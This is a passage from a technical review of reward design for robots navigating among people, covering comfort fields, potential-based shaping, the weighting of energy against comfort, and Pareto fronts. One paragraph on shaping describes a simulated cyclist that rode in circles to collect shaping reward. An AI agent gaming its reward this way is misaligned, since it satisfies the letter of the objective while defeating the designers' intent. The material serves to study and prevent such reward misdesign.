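Soualhi and colleagues then varied the weight λ in the circle scenario. A larger λ increased the minimum distance and the time to collision and reduced the time within 0.45 m. If λ was too large, fewer trips succeeded because the robot avoided narrow gaps it could have used. They also varied how far and how widely the robot could see, and found that a larger distance from people does not always mean more considerate behaviour. With a narrow or short view, the robot sometimes kept further from people but reached its goal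 less often, which they attributed to easier, less crowded encounters.

### Why a field that ignored heading trained better

People generally seem to need more room in front of them than behind, so many path planners use a field that extends further in the direction a person is walking. Soualhi and colleagues tested such a field, and it did worse than a round one. With AttnGraph, the robot spent 11.65% of its time within 0.45 m of people, compared with 6.55% for the round field. With MultiSoc, the figures were 13.78% and 9.20%. In both cases, the heading-aware field also did slightly worse than having no comfort term, although the MultiSoc figure varied a lot between training runs. The robot didn't learn to keep out of the space in front of people either, as its intrusions were split almost evenly between front and back with both fields.

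Soualhi and colleagues suggest that a field that rotates whenever a pedestrian turns makes the reward too erratic to learn from. The averaging may also contribute, because it blurs the map over several metres, so the difference between the space in front of a person and behind them hardly affects the reward. This would explain why the robot learned no preference between the two, but not why it intruded more often. The result therefore doesn't rule out using a pedestrian's heading in a comfort term that takes the field's value at the robot's own position, as a reward built on the social locomotion model can.

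### Rewarding the change in cost

The comfort term of Soualhi and colleagues at step t depends on how much the cost has changed since the previous step:

rₜ = −λ(Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁)

The robot incurs a penalty for moving into a more crowded area and gets a reward for leaving it. They chose the change over the cost itself because it can give a less noisy learning signal. But it also alters what the agent has to pay for. Suppose the term applies to steps 1 to n of a trip. Without discounting, the rewards add up to:

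−λ[(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + … + (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁)] = λ(C₀ − Cₙ)

When the comfort term at each step is the change in cost from the previous step, the sum over a path is telescoping. Every cost between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. A robot that cuts through the middle of a crowd therefore gets the same total as one that goes around it, provided that the two have the same starting cost and the same final cost.

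Discounting leaves a remainder. The cost C₁ enters the first reward with the factor −λγ and the second with +λγ², which together make −λγ(1 − γ). The same happens at each later step, so the discounted total is:

λγC₀ − λγⁿCₙ − λ(1 − γ)(γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Cₙ₋₁)

The last part is an ordinary penalty on the cost at each step, with a weight of λ(1 − γ), which is 0.15 when λ = 15 and γ = 0.99. If the robot spends ten steps in a place where C is 0.1 higher, it loses 0.15 before discounting. A direct penalty of λC would subtract 15 over the same steps, more than the reward for reaching the goal.

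The comfort weight therefore depends on the discount factor. If a designer raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the agent more patient, the weight per step drops from 0.15 to 0.015. The progress reward shrinks in the same way because it is also based on changes. At γ = 0.99, it amounts to a penalty of 0.01 per step for each metre left to the goal, so an increase of 0.1 in C counts as much as being 1.5 m further away. Raising γ doesn't change the ratio between the two terms, but it makes both smaller relative to the collision penalty and the goal reward.

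The starting cost C₀ is the same for every route, but the final cost Cₙ has a weight of λγⁿ, a hundred times what a step in the middle of the trip would have at the same point. The agent therefore has a much stronger incentive to reach its goal when few people are around than to avoid people along the way.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent while it learns, can teach the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated cyclist that rode in circles to collect its shaping reward. If a comfort term rewarded a robot for moving away from people but did not penalise it for approaching them, the robot could likewise collect reward by repeatedly approaching someone and backing away.

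Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which added rewards are safe from this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the potential is. The proof is again a telescoping sum. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, if the first reward counts in full, the return of a trip of T steps changes by exactly γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence the starting state s₀, and the other term goes to zero if the task never ends and the potential is bounded. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the condition as an endless task or one with an absorbing state, a final state that the agent never leaves. In a task that ends, the potential of the final state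 has to be zero, or at least the same for every ending, because otherwise the leftover term favours some endings over others.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward (apart from rescaling the original one) can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee applies to potentials that stay fixed during training.

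The comfort term of Soualhi and colleagues almost has this form. With the potential Φ = −λC, the safe version would be −λ(γCₜ − Cₜ₋₁). Their term omits the γ, which adds −λ(1 − γ)Cₜ to the safe version. This is the same penalty of 0.15 per unit of cost as before.

If the comfort term included γ and had a final potential of zero, a perfectly trained agent would behave as though the term were absent. That is desirable for a hint meant only to speed up learning, but it defeats the purpose of a comfort term, which is to make a different route the best one. This term therefore affects the best policy only through the missing γ and the final cost.

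Easier learning could still explain part of Soualhi and colleagues' results. The field gives the agent feedback at nearly every step, and MultiSoc reached its goal in the corridor far more often with it, although this could also be because staying out of crowds prevented collisions. Training the same networks once with the γ included and once with a plain penalty of 0.15C would help separate the two effects, but they report neither run.

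### Comfort as the other person's effort

Some researchers define comfort by what the person has to do in response to the robot, because distance alone can be misleading. A robot that crosses 2 m in front of someone can force them to slow down, but a penalty that ends at 0.5 m would not count this. The same penalty would count a robot that passes 40 cm behind them, even though it may not affect their walk.

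Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, write the cost to the person as:

‖x_h − g_h‖ + w·Σ‖u_h‖²

Here x_h is the position the person is expected to reach by the end of the next three seconds, g_h is their goal, u_h is their acceleration at each half-second step, and w is a weight. (The printed formula has the robot's control signal in place of u_h, presumably by mistake.) The comfort term is large if the person is held up or has to swerve or brake. A separate safety term covers closeness, and the robot's planner adds both to terms for the robot's own effort and the signals it sends. In a user study where a person and the robot crossed paths, the planner reduced people's effort compared with simple collision avoidance. The robot could also signal its intention through a wearable device, so the comfort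 term may account for only part of the reduction.

This formula also charges the robot for effort the person would have made anyway, for instance to walk round a pillar. Hu, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, avoid this by comparing two predictions. For each plan the robots might carry out, their system predicts how a person would move, and it does the same for a fixed reference plan. The "response burden" is the difference between the two:

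B = w_v · mean‖v − v⁰‖² + w_a · mean‖a − a⁰‖²

Here v and a are the velocities and accelerations in the plan under consideration, and v⁰ and a⁰ are those in the reference plan. As in Che and colleagues' work, closeness has its own term. Compared with a system that considered only the task, the full system lowered both penalties in simulation but made moderately less progress.

The result depends on the reference plan. If the robots already get in people's way under that plan, another plan that obstructs people just as much has no burden. The formula also counts every change as a burden, even when a person walks faster because a robot has made room for them.

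Measuring comfort as effort lets a designer compare a person's discomfort and the robot's energy use in the same unit. By the walking formulas, one stop and restart takes a 70 kg person about 410 J, while the 27 cm detour takes the 20 kg robot about 9 J. A designer who values the two kinds of energy equally would send the robot on the detour whenever it saves a person a stop. However, the squared accelerations in these formulas are only a rough measure of energy, and measuring effort misses discomfort that takes no energy, such as fright.

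Effort is also harder to use in training than distance because it requires a realistic model of how people react. Che et al. and Hu et al. use it in planners that predict those reactions. Van Der Meer et al. and Vaglio et al. make their robots invisible to the simulated pedestrians during training so that the robot learns to do all the avoiding. These pedestrians never swerve or brake for the robot, so the effort they spend responding to it would be zero however intrusively it drove.

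## Adding the terms: a worked reward with energy, progress and social influence

A comfort term changes an agent's route only if it is large enough compared with the other terms. *RLSLM* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives every constant in a reward that combines energy, progress towards the goal and discomfort. The name combines reinforcement learning (RL) with the social locomotion model (SLM), an earlier formula for how people keep their distance from one another when walking. Readers can use the constants to calculate how far the agent should detour to avoid making someone uncomfortable. That distance depends less on the energy and comfort terms than on the bonus for reaching the goal.

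### From walkers' detours to a field

The social locomotion model comes from Zhou, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Human-behaviour-based social locomotion model improves the humanization of social robots*. They asked people to walk past virtual humans to a target and recorded which way people went around them and the exact path they took. The abstracts of *The 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision (APCV), 2019* (2019) include an early form of the experiment, in which participants walked toward a pillar past a virtual human who faced different directions, and the researchers measured the space participants avoided.

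The 2022 experiments covered more situations. In one, 25 people walked past a virtual human who stood in one of nine positions and faced one of four directions. In another, they met two virtual humans who stood 2, 3 or 4 m apart. In a third, they walked toward a target 13 m away, and after 3 m a virtual human appeared at one of five positions and set off at 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the participant's natural speed.

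From such paths, Zhou, Miao and colleagues built a field that assigns each point near a person a value for social influence. The value is high where walkers make wide detours. They compared the predictions of their model, Kirby's COMPANION planner and n-Body, a geometric rule for avoiding collisions, with people's real paths. According to NYU Shanghai's *ECNU Researchers Make a Significant Breakthrough in Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2022), the model worked well in virtual and real scenes with several moving people. On a robot, it earned higher comfort ratings than earlier algorithms did. The team also tested how scaling other people's fields affected the robot's navigation, which makes sense because a field fitted to human walkers may not suit a robot.

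The field therefore records how walkers avoid people, not what the people they pass feel, and the virtual humans in the experiments felt nothing. Walkers may keep their distance out of politeness, but also because they are uneasy themselves or want to be sure of avoiding a collision. Consideration for sitters can't explain why participants in Suchojad and colleagues' virtual train station left room for sitters' legs even when the benches were empty.

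Once the field becomes a comfort term, it matters whose discomfort it represents. Kou and colleagues first described high values as discomfort "that the agent may cause to others", then changed this to "mutual discomfort" in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026. In both versions, they also call the field an influence imposed on the agent. This last description is closest to the experiments, because Zhou, Miao and colleagues measured the behaviour of the walker rather than the bystanders. Walkers and bystanders may well want similar distances, but this needs evidence from bystanders.

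### The formula, with numbers

The influence between an agent and a person resembles Newton's law of gravity, with a value for each of them multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance d:

F = I_agent · I_person / d²

Each value has three parts:

I = m·f(θₕ) + n + c·I_CA

The angle θₕ lies between the direction someone faces and the line to the other. The function f is the cosine of this angle, or zero if the cosine is negative, so the first part is largest when someone looks straight at the other and vanishes when they face sideways or away. The second part, n, is the same in every direction. The third depends on the size of the body, which the model treats as an ellipse when seen from above:

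I_CA = ab / √(a²·cos²θ + b²·sin²θ)

Here θ is the angle between the line to the other and the long axis of the ellipse, which runs from shoulder to shoulder. I_CA is half the body's width across the other's path, which is 28.5 cm when the other approaches from the front and 17.5 cm from the side.

| Constant | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| m, weight on facing the other | 0.321 | 0.438 |
| n, the same in every direction | 0.856 | 0.630 |
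| c, weight on body size | 1.430 | 1.430 |
| a and b, half the body's width and depth | 0.285 m, 0.175 m | 0.285 m, 0.175 m |

The lengths a and b come from measurements of human bodies, and m and n from fitting the model to behaviour. A last fitted constant, K = 10.180, puts a ceiling on the field:

F′ = min(F/K, 1)

Suppose the agent is 1 m from a person who is facing it, and is walking straight towards them. The agent's value is 0.321 + 0.856 + 1.430 × 0.285 = 1.585, and the person's is 0.438 + 0.630 + 0.408 = 1.476. Their product is 2.34, and dividing it by the ceiling of 10.18 gives 0.23. The field reaches its ceiling at 0.48 m, just outside Hall's intimate zone. At 3.6 m it is below 0.02, though it never drops to zero.

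The table gives the field for other positions at the same distance. These values and the other sums below follow from the printed formulas, but Kou and colleagues do not report them.

| Position, 1 m apart | Field F′ | Charge per step at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent approaches from the front | 0.230 | 0.115 |
| Agent approaches from behind | 0.161 | 0.081 |
| Agent crosses in front of the person | 0.160 | 0.080 |
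| Agent crosses behind the person | 0.113 | 0.056 |
| Agent passes shoulder to shoulder | 0.096 | 0.048 |

The field is 42% stronger in front of a person than behind them, but it falls with the square of the distance, so the agent only has to step back from 1 m to 1.19 m to cancel the difference. The agent's heading also matters. Walking away from someone's back at 1 m gives 0.129, little more than half the value for walking up to their face.

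### The reward

At every step except the last, the agent receives:

r = R_d + R_e + σ·R_s

R_d is the progress term, the distance the agent has moved closer to the goal divided by the step length, l = 45 cm. R_e is the energy term, a constant −α with α = 1. R_s is the sum of F′ over everyone in the scene, and its weight σ is normally 0.5. The last step adds C = 500 if the agent has reached the goal, and −500 if it has left the area or run out of steps. The goal counts as reached once it is less than one step away.

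A step straight towards the goal gains 1 for progress and loses 1 for energy, for a total of 0. A step to the side totals −1, and a step away from the goal totals −2. Without discounting, progress adds up to almost the same amount on every route to the goal, because the intermediate distances cancel in the sum. Energy and progress together therefore amount to a penalty of 1 for every 45 cm walked beyond the straight-line distance.

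Kou and colleagues point out that the energy term ignores turning. A 70 kg walker uses about 103 J for a step of this length, according to the formula of Brown and colleagues, so one unit of reward represents that much energy.

Kou and colleagues train the agent in a virtual area of 15 by 15 m. It observes its own position and the relative position and orientation of each person, and can step in any direction. They use advantage actor-critic, a standard method in which one neural network, the actor, chooses the movements and another, the critic, estimates the return. The resulting paths are jagged, so the researchers smooth them afterwards, and the path a person sees differs slightly from the one the reward applied to.

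Each training run lasts only 10,000 steps, a thousandth of what Soualhi and colleagues used. This is enough for about 450 crossings of 10 m, at 22 steps each. The task is also much easier, because nobody else in the room moves and Kou and colleagues train separately for each type of scenario. With people standing still, learning is not strictly necessary. In *Comfort-Aware Trajectory Optimization for Immersive Human-Robot Interaction*, Kou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the same social locomotion model without a learned policy. They searched for a good path directly with Nelder-Mead, which improves a solution by trying nearby ones.

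### What a metre of room is worth

At σ = 0.5, a step taken 1 m from someone's face carries a social penalty of 0.115, while an extra step carries an energy penalty of 1. An extra step is therefore worth taking only if it avoids about nine steps at that distance. Even at its maximum, when the agent is practically touching the person, the social penalty is only 0.5 per step.

The choice of route depends on the total reward over the whole trip. In the 10 m room, suppose the person stands halfway along the line and faces the agent. If the agent walks straight to a point 1 m to the person's side and then straight to the goal, the social penalties add up to 0.48. This is equivalent to 22 cm of extra walking, or about 50 J for the 70 kg walker.

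If the agent instead stays on the line and walks through the person, the penalties add up to 1.84, which is less than the energy of two extra steps. Most navigation rewards add a large penalty for a collision, but the printed RLSLM reward has none, so only the social term keeps the agent from walking through people.

### A plus sign where a minus should be

The field is never negative, and Kou and colleagues add it to the reward with a plus sign, so the formula, taken literally, rewards the agent for intruding. It would earn 1.84 for walking through the person and 0.48 for passing at 1 m, so the straight line would be the best route as well as the shortest. The agent would still not linger near people, because each wasted step loses 1 in energy and gains at most 0.5 per person.

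The plus sign is in both the 2025 and the 2026 versions, but it is almost certainly a slip. In the experiments, the agent kept further away when σ was higher, as it would if the program subtracted the field. The printed formula for the return also mistakenly multiplies every reward by γ instead of γᵗ, which would scale the rewards without discounting later ones. Kou and colleagues have released their code, and anyone reusing the reward should check there how it combines the terms. The rest of the arithmetic here assumes a minus sign and ordinary discounting.

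### The goal bonus sets the price of a detour

The discount factor in the main text is 0.9, which is low for a navigation task, and the goal bonus is much larger than the other terms. Together they heavily penalize delay. Ten steps from the goal, roughly where the agent draws level with the person, the bonus is worth 500 × 0.9¹⁰ = 174. If the agent takes one step longer, the bonus is worth 157, so the delay lowers the return by 17, in addition to the energy penalty of 1. The intrusion penalty is at most 0.5 per person per step.

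In their appendix, Kou and colleagues give γ as 0.8 instead. The same delay then costs 10.7, which doesn't change the picture.

A detour can still be worthwhile, because going around one person adds very little distance. A 1 m sidestep lengthens the 10 m path by only 20 cm, less than half a step. Since the agent moves in whole steps and only has to get within 45 cm of the goal, it takes 22 steps with or without the sidestep. It can move aside by up to about 1.3 m without needing a 23rd step.

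Within those 22 steps, the agent loses no bonus and spends no extra energy, because the energy term penalizes steps and the number of steps is the same. The wider route only lowers its progress reward. The last step earns the bonus but no progress, and just before it the agent is slightly further from the goal than it would be on the straight line. For a 1 m sidestep, this lowers the progress reward by 0.42. The social penalty falls from 1.84 to 0.48, so the sidestep raises the total reward by 0.94. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the sidestep is still better, but its advantage shrinks to about 0.23 when counted from the start of the trip.

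The energy term therefore has so little influence on the route that setting α to zero would barely change the best path. The term is equal for two routes with the same number of steps. If one route takes an extra step, the delay to the bonus reduces the return 17 times as much as the added energy does. In practice, the reward balances progress and arrival time against social influence, although Kou and colleagues present it as a balance between mechanical energy and social influence.

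The problem becomes serious when avoiding an intrusion takes an extra step. Suppose two people stand 2 m apart, talking face to face on either side of the agent's path. Walking between them reduces the reward by 0.93 in total. Going around them with more than about 30 cm to spare takes at least one more step, which reduces the reward by about 18. A fully trained agent should therefore walk between them, even at σ = 2, where the penalty for doing so is 3.7.

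Kou and colleagues report that their agent learned to stay out of groups. The printed reward could produce this behavior if the group stands to one side of the line, or if the path is long, since a longer path leaves more room to sidestep within the same number of steps. Other possible explanations are that the trained policies were some way from optimal, or that the program differs from the printed formula in more than the sign.

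A smaller bonus would restore the energy term's influence. With a bonus of 10, the size Soualhi and colleagues use, the same delay would reduce the discounted bonus by 0.35 at γ = 0.9, so energy would account for most of the penalty for an extra step. With their γ of 0.99 as well, the reduction would be only 0.09. In a reward like this one, the goal bonus and the discount factor also determine how much room the agent gives people, although designers often treat the bonus as a signal to finish the trip and the discount factor as a setting for the learning algorithm.

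### Charging for closeness or for changes in closeness

RLSLM charges for the value of the field at every step, so its social charges do not cancel over the trip.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, combine similar ingredients in another way. They put the distance to the goal and the closeness to people into a single potential:

Φ = −w_g·‖p − g‖ − η·(w_I·C_I + w_P·C_P)

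Here p is the robot's position, g is the goal, C_I and C_P are penalties for being in people's intimate and personal zones, and the w's are weights. The robot is rewarded for the change in potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and a separate basic reward includes the collision penalty. Ng and colleagues showed that shaping rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged, so the comfort terms should not alter it. Zhang and colleagues note that this guarantee holds only if the agent observes the full state. Their robot doesn't, so they treat the potential as an aid to training.

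This is enough for their purpose, which is to have the robot cross very dense crowds without colliding or freezing. They trained it among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3 by 3 m area and tested it with up to 21. It reached its goal in more than 99% of trips and did so without a collision in 86%. The form used in RLSLM is the better choice for a designer who wants the robot to take a longer path to spare people discomfort.

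A sum over everyone nearby grows with the size of the crowd, so an agent with a fixed weight avoids people more strongly in a full hall than in a nearly empty one. RLSLM leaves this problem open, while Zhang and colleagues address it by lowering the factor η as more people come near. In RLSLM, one person at the ceiling adds a penalty of 0.5 per step, and three add 1.5, which is more than the energy of a step. Kou and colleagues tested only scenes with one or three people, where the problem matters less.

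### Four values of the social weight

Kou and colleagues trained the agent with σ set to 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 and measured its maximum deviation from the straight line. At σ = 0 it took the shortest path. The deviation grew with each increase in σ, and they describe the behaviour at σ = 2 as overly conservative.

The last column of the table shows which sidestep has the highest return under the printed reward in the 10 m room. This assumes that the person stands on the line facing the agent, γ is 0.9 and the route is two straight legs.

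| σ | Charge per step at 1 m, face to face | Highest charge per person per step | Best sidestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.5 | about 0.8 m |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1 | about 1.0 m |
| 2 | 0.46 | 2 | about 1.25 m |

Quadrupling σ from 0.5 to 2 widens the best sidestep by only about 60%, because the lost progress grows with the square of the sidestep, while the social penalty falls roughly in inverse proportion to it. The best sidestep therefore grows with the cube root of σ. Making the agent keep twice as far away requires raising σ about eightfold, and beyond 1.3 m even that fails, because the agent would need an extra step.

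A sidestep of 1.25 m is about the distance roboticists usually ask for when they close Hall's personal zone to a passing robot, so it is hardly overly conservative. The trained agent at σ = 2 therefore probably swung out further than the printed reward justifies, although the scenes Kou and colleagues used may also have differed from this one. After such short training, the agent may well have learned to stay away from people but not yet how much each extra step reduced its reward.

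The sweep confirms that changing σ shifts the agent's behaviour in the expected direction. Kou and colleagues present this as evidence that the model is easy to interpret. A designer can indeed predict the direction of the shift, but its size is harder to predict because it depends on γ, the bonus and the length of a step.

### Removing parts of the field

Kou and colleagues also removed the parts of the field one at a time, retraining the agent each time. To test the part that depends on heading, they used 42 scenes in which one person stood on the straight line to the goal, facing at least 30° away from it. The agent passed in front of the person in 5 scenes with the full field and in 23 without the heading part. They report the second result as 57.76%, but 23 of 42 is 54.8%.

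Without the heading part, passing in front of a person and passing behind are equivalent, so about half the passes should be in front, and 23 of 42 is close to that. With the heading part, only five were in front, far below half, so the agent did learn to prefer passing behind people.

But the preference for passing behind is weak. If the agent walks past in a straight line 1 m away, the penalties add up to 0.47 in front of the person and 0.35 behind them. The difference of 0.11 is equivalent to about 5 cm of walking. It determines the route in these scenes because the person stands exactly on the line and both routes are equally long, just as a crude penalty was enough to make the agents of Chen and colleagues pass on the right. If the person stood roughly 10 cm off the line, the shorter route would have the higher return even if it passed in front of them. The test therefore shows that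 the person's heading decides between equally long routes. To find out whether the agent would take a longer route to avoid crossing in front of someone, Kou and colleagues would have to repeat the test with people standing progressively further to one side.

It is also surprising that the agent learned the preference in about 450 crossings. Halfway through the trip, the critic has to estimate a return of around 170, and an error of 0.1% in that estimate is larger than the difference between the two sides. This is another reason to suspect that the program weights the terms differently from the printed formula.

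Kou and colleagues tested the other two parts in 21 scenes with one person. When they removed either the constant part n or the part for body size, the agent kept closer to the straight line, which they interpret as less stable and less compliant navigation. However, removing any part also weakens the field as a whole. Face to face, the field drops by 74% without n and by 46% without the body-size part. Lowering σ would have had a similar effect, so we can't tell from this result what either part contributes. They could have found out by raising σ to offset the loss and then comparing the paths.

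### Heading in a still room and in a moving crowd

In the crowd simulation of Soualhi and colleagues, by contrast, a field that depended on heading did worse than a round one, and the robot did not learn to prefer the space behind people. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

Kou and colleagues give their agent the direction each person faces. The robot in the crowd simulation receives only people's positions, so it would have to infer the directions its reward depends on from how people have moved. The people in RLSLM also stand still, so their fields never rotate during a trip.

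RLSLM also penalizes the agent for the field at its own position, where front and back differ by 42%. It does not use the averaging that blurs this difference in the crowd simulation.

Soualhi and colleagues' measure of success may also have put the heading-aware field at a disadvantage. They counted time within 0.45 m of anyone, in any direction. A field that requires less room behind people lets the robot pass closer there, which counts as a failure under this measure. This could account for part of the difference in results between the two fields, but it does not explain why the robot came as close in front of people as behind them.

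So the results are compatible. RLSLM's agent learned to use people's headings when it could see them, nobody moved and both ways round were equally long. None of these conditions holds in a busy corridor, and neither team has tried a field like RLSLM's among moving people whose headings the robot can see. In crowds, the round field is the safer choice for now because it is the one that has reduced close encounters there. In a waiting room or gallery, where people mostly stand or sit, the heading term is easy to include and seems to send the agent round the side most people would choose.

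## Choosing the weight between energy and comfort

Kou and colleagues normally multiply their social term by 0.5, and Soualhi and colleagues multiply theirs by 15. The second robot doesn't necessarily give people more room, even though its weight is thirty times larger, because the two weights multiply different quantities and each can be interpreted only relative to the other numbers in its own reward.

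### Units and scaling

In the simplest case, a designer gives every trip a cost and trains the agent to make it as small as possible:

C = E + w·I

Suppose E is the energy in joules, I is the intrusion, measured as the number of seconds the robot spends within 1.2 m of somebody, and w is the weight. With w = 10, the agent should spend up to 10 J to spare a person one second of intrusion, which is enough to drive the 20 kg robot about 30 cm. If E is then measured in kilojoules and w stays at 10, the agent should spend up to 10,000 J, enough to drive about 300 m, to spare the same second.

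Equal weights are no more neutral than any others. With w = 1, a second of intrusion counts as much as one joule of energy, a rate nobody would choose. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, make the same point about Lunar Lander, a standard test in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The test's reward adds eight terms whose scales differ too much for equal weights to work.

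Dividing each term by its largest value removes the units, but that largest value then affects the term's weight. If the longest intrusion in a set of test scenes is 20 seconds, each second counts as 0.05. Adding one crowded scene with 40 seconds of intrusion reduces this to 0.025.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suspect that researchers tune weights by trial and error partly because they have no principled way to compare different units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing each outcome in money, based on what people would pay for it. This approach has a precedent at the US Department of Transportation, which valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020.

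For the robot in the 10 m room, the energy cost is easy to calculate. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 9 J for the 27 cm detour costs the operator a dollar for every two million detours. The detour also takes about a quarter of a second. If an hour of the robot's time is worth 5 dollars (a made-up figure), the lost time costs roughly 750 times as much as the energy. Unless battery capacity is the limiting factor, an operator comparing monetary costs is therefore mainly trading time against comfort. Being brushed past is harder to price because there is no market for it.

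### The Pareto front

A designer can rule out dominated behaviours without choosing a weight. One behaviour dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The behaviours that nothing dominates form the Pareto front.

*EmoBipedNav* (Zhu, Raju and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with data. A simulated two-legged robot, Digit, had to walk 8 m through pedestrians and obstacles in 500 trials for each of seven navigation methods. The times are averages over successful trials, and the last column counts the steps Digit took inside the discomfort zone of a person or obstacle.

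| Method | Successful trips | Average time | Discomfort steps in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 89.2% | 27.20 s | 415 |
| LiDAR-SAC | 93.2% | 27.24 s | 766 |
| DRL-VO* | 91.2% | 28.16 s | 318 |
| EmoBipedNav | 95.0% | 28.83 s | 226 |
| OGM | 94.4% | 29.45 s | 312 |
| Single-LGM | 92.8% | 33.15 s | 546 |
| LNDNL | 66.0% | 38.13 s | 301 |

The Pareto front depends on which objectives the designer measures. On time and discomfort alone, only DWA, DRL-VO* and EmoBipedNav are on it. EmoBipedNav dominates the three slowest methods, and DWA dominates LiDAR-SAC. If success also counts, LiDAR-SAC joins the front, because it succeeds more often than DWA and is faster than all the other methods.

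A designer can trace the front by trying a series of weights and noting which behaviour has the lowest weighted sum at each. Here, DWA is best if avoiding one discomfort step is worth less than about 4.3 seconds of delay, and EmoBipedNav is best if it is worth more. DRL-VO* is on the front but is not best at any weight. It misses by only about 0.1 seconds, so another 500 trials could change that, but even without noise, a behaviour on the front can fail to be best at any weight.

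### A route that no weight selects

Suppose a robot has three routes past a group of people.

| Route | Extra energy | Intrusion | Cost at w = 0.5 | Cost at w = 1 | Cost at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Wide | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

No route dominates another, so all three are on the front. The middle route has a lower weighted total than the straight one only if 6 + 6w < 10w, which requires w > 1.5, and a lower total than the wide one only if 6 + 6w < 10, which requires w < 0.67. No weight satisfies both conditions. A designer who slowly raises the weight will see the robot switch from the straight route to the wide one at w = 1, and may conclude that no compromise exists.

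The designer can instead cap intrusion at, say, 7 units and minimise energy within that limit. This rules out the straight route and selects the middle one, which uses 6 units of energy, while the other remaining route uses 10. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this kind of rule, in which the agent must meet a threshold on one objective and then optimises the other.

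The robot could also flip a coin before each trip to choose between the straight route and the wide one. This gives (5, 5) on average, which is better than the middle route on both counts. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can act at random, but may miss some if policies must be deterministic. Once coin flips are allowed, the middle route is no longer Pareto-optimal, so the weighted sum doesn't need to find it.

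The even mixture's average intrusion of 5 is of little benefit to the people in the group, because the intrusion on each trip is still either 10 or 0. Training with a weighted sum also has no particular tendency to find the even mixture. At w = 1, both extremes and every mixture of them have a weighted sum of 10, and at any other weight one of the extremes has a lower sum than every mixture.

If an intrusion of 10 is more than twice as bad as one of 5, the designer can build that into the comfort term. Squaring the intrusion turns the three scores into 100, 36 and 0, and the middle route then wins for weights between 0.094 and 0.111, a range so narrow that a coarse search would probably miss it. So the shape of the comfort term affects which routes the designer can select by changing the weight.

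*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested the problem in a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine can collect a nearby treasure quickly or travel further for a bigger one. Even with 11 weight settings, the weighted sum missed the solutions in the dented parts of the front. Chebyshev scalarisation, which ranks each solution by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal, found more of them but not all. In the example, Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights would choose the middle route, because that route's worst score is 6 and the others' is 10.

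A robot going around one person in an open room doesn't have this problem. Each extra bit of clearance takes more energy than the last and reduces the person's discomfort by less, so the front has no dents, and the robot gradually moves farther from the person as the weight on comfort rises. Dents can appear when the robot must choose between separate routes, such as going between two people who are talking or around them, or taking a crowded corridor or a longer way around.

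### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers train an agent, watch it, change the weights and train again. Zhu and colleagues did this for the robot Digit. Their reward is 0.5 for reaching the goal, 0.3 for each metre of progress, −0.6 for a collision and −0.1 for each step inside a discomfort zone. The zone around a pedestrian extends 0.2, 0.35 or 0.5 m, depending on whether the person looks happy, neutral or upset. When they raised the discomfort penalty, for example to the 0.6 used for collisions, the robot caused fewer discomfort events but took longer to arrive. They do not report the detailed results, and they call their final choice feasible but suboptimal.

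The reward has no energy term or step penalty, so only the discount factor of 0.99 makes the robot hurry. Halfway across, with Digit walking at its top speed of 0.4 m/s, the rest of the trip is worth about 1.4, and each step of waiting reduces that by 1%. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot should wait for up to 7 steps, or about 3 seconds, to avoid one step of discomfort. With a penalty of 0.6, it should wait for more than 50 steps, or over 20 seconds, on a trip that normally takes under 30. A designer who raises the penalty to make discomfort "as bad as a collision" might not expect such a long wait.

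Knox and colleagues propose checking a reward without training an agent, by comparing the return for a vehicle that never leaves its parking space with the return for one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine published driving rewards they checked gave the crash a higher return. For each reward, they also calculated the crash rate above which staying parked would be the better option. In all nine cases, that rate was at least as high as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

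The robot rewards aren't much better. Under the Digit reward, walking 4 m and then hitting someone earns 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 without discounting, while standing still earns nothing. In Zhou and colleagues' crowd simulation, reaching the goal earns 1 and a collision earns −0.25, so setting off earns more on average than staying put if the robot succeeds in more than a fifth of its trips. Designers could check the comfort term the same way, by asking how many seconds of delay it is worth to avoid one close pass and comparing the answer with the number their reward implies.

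### What studies of reward design have found

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 experts said they had designed their most recent reward the same way.

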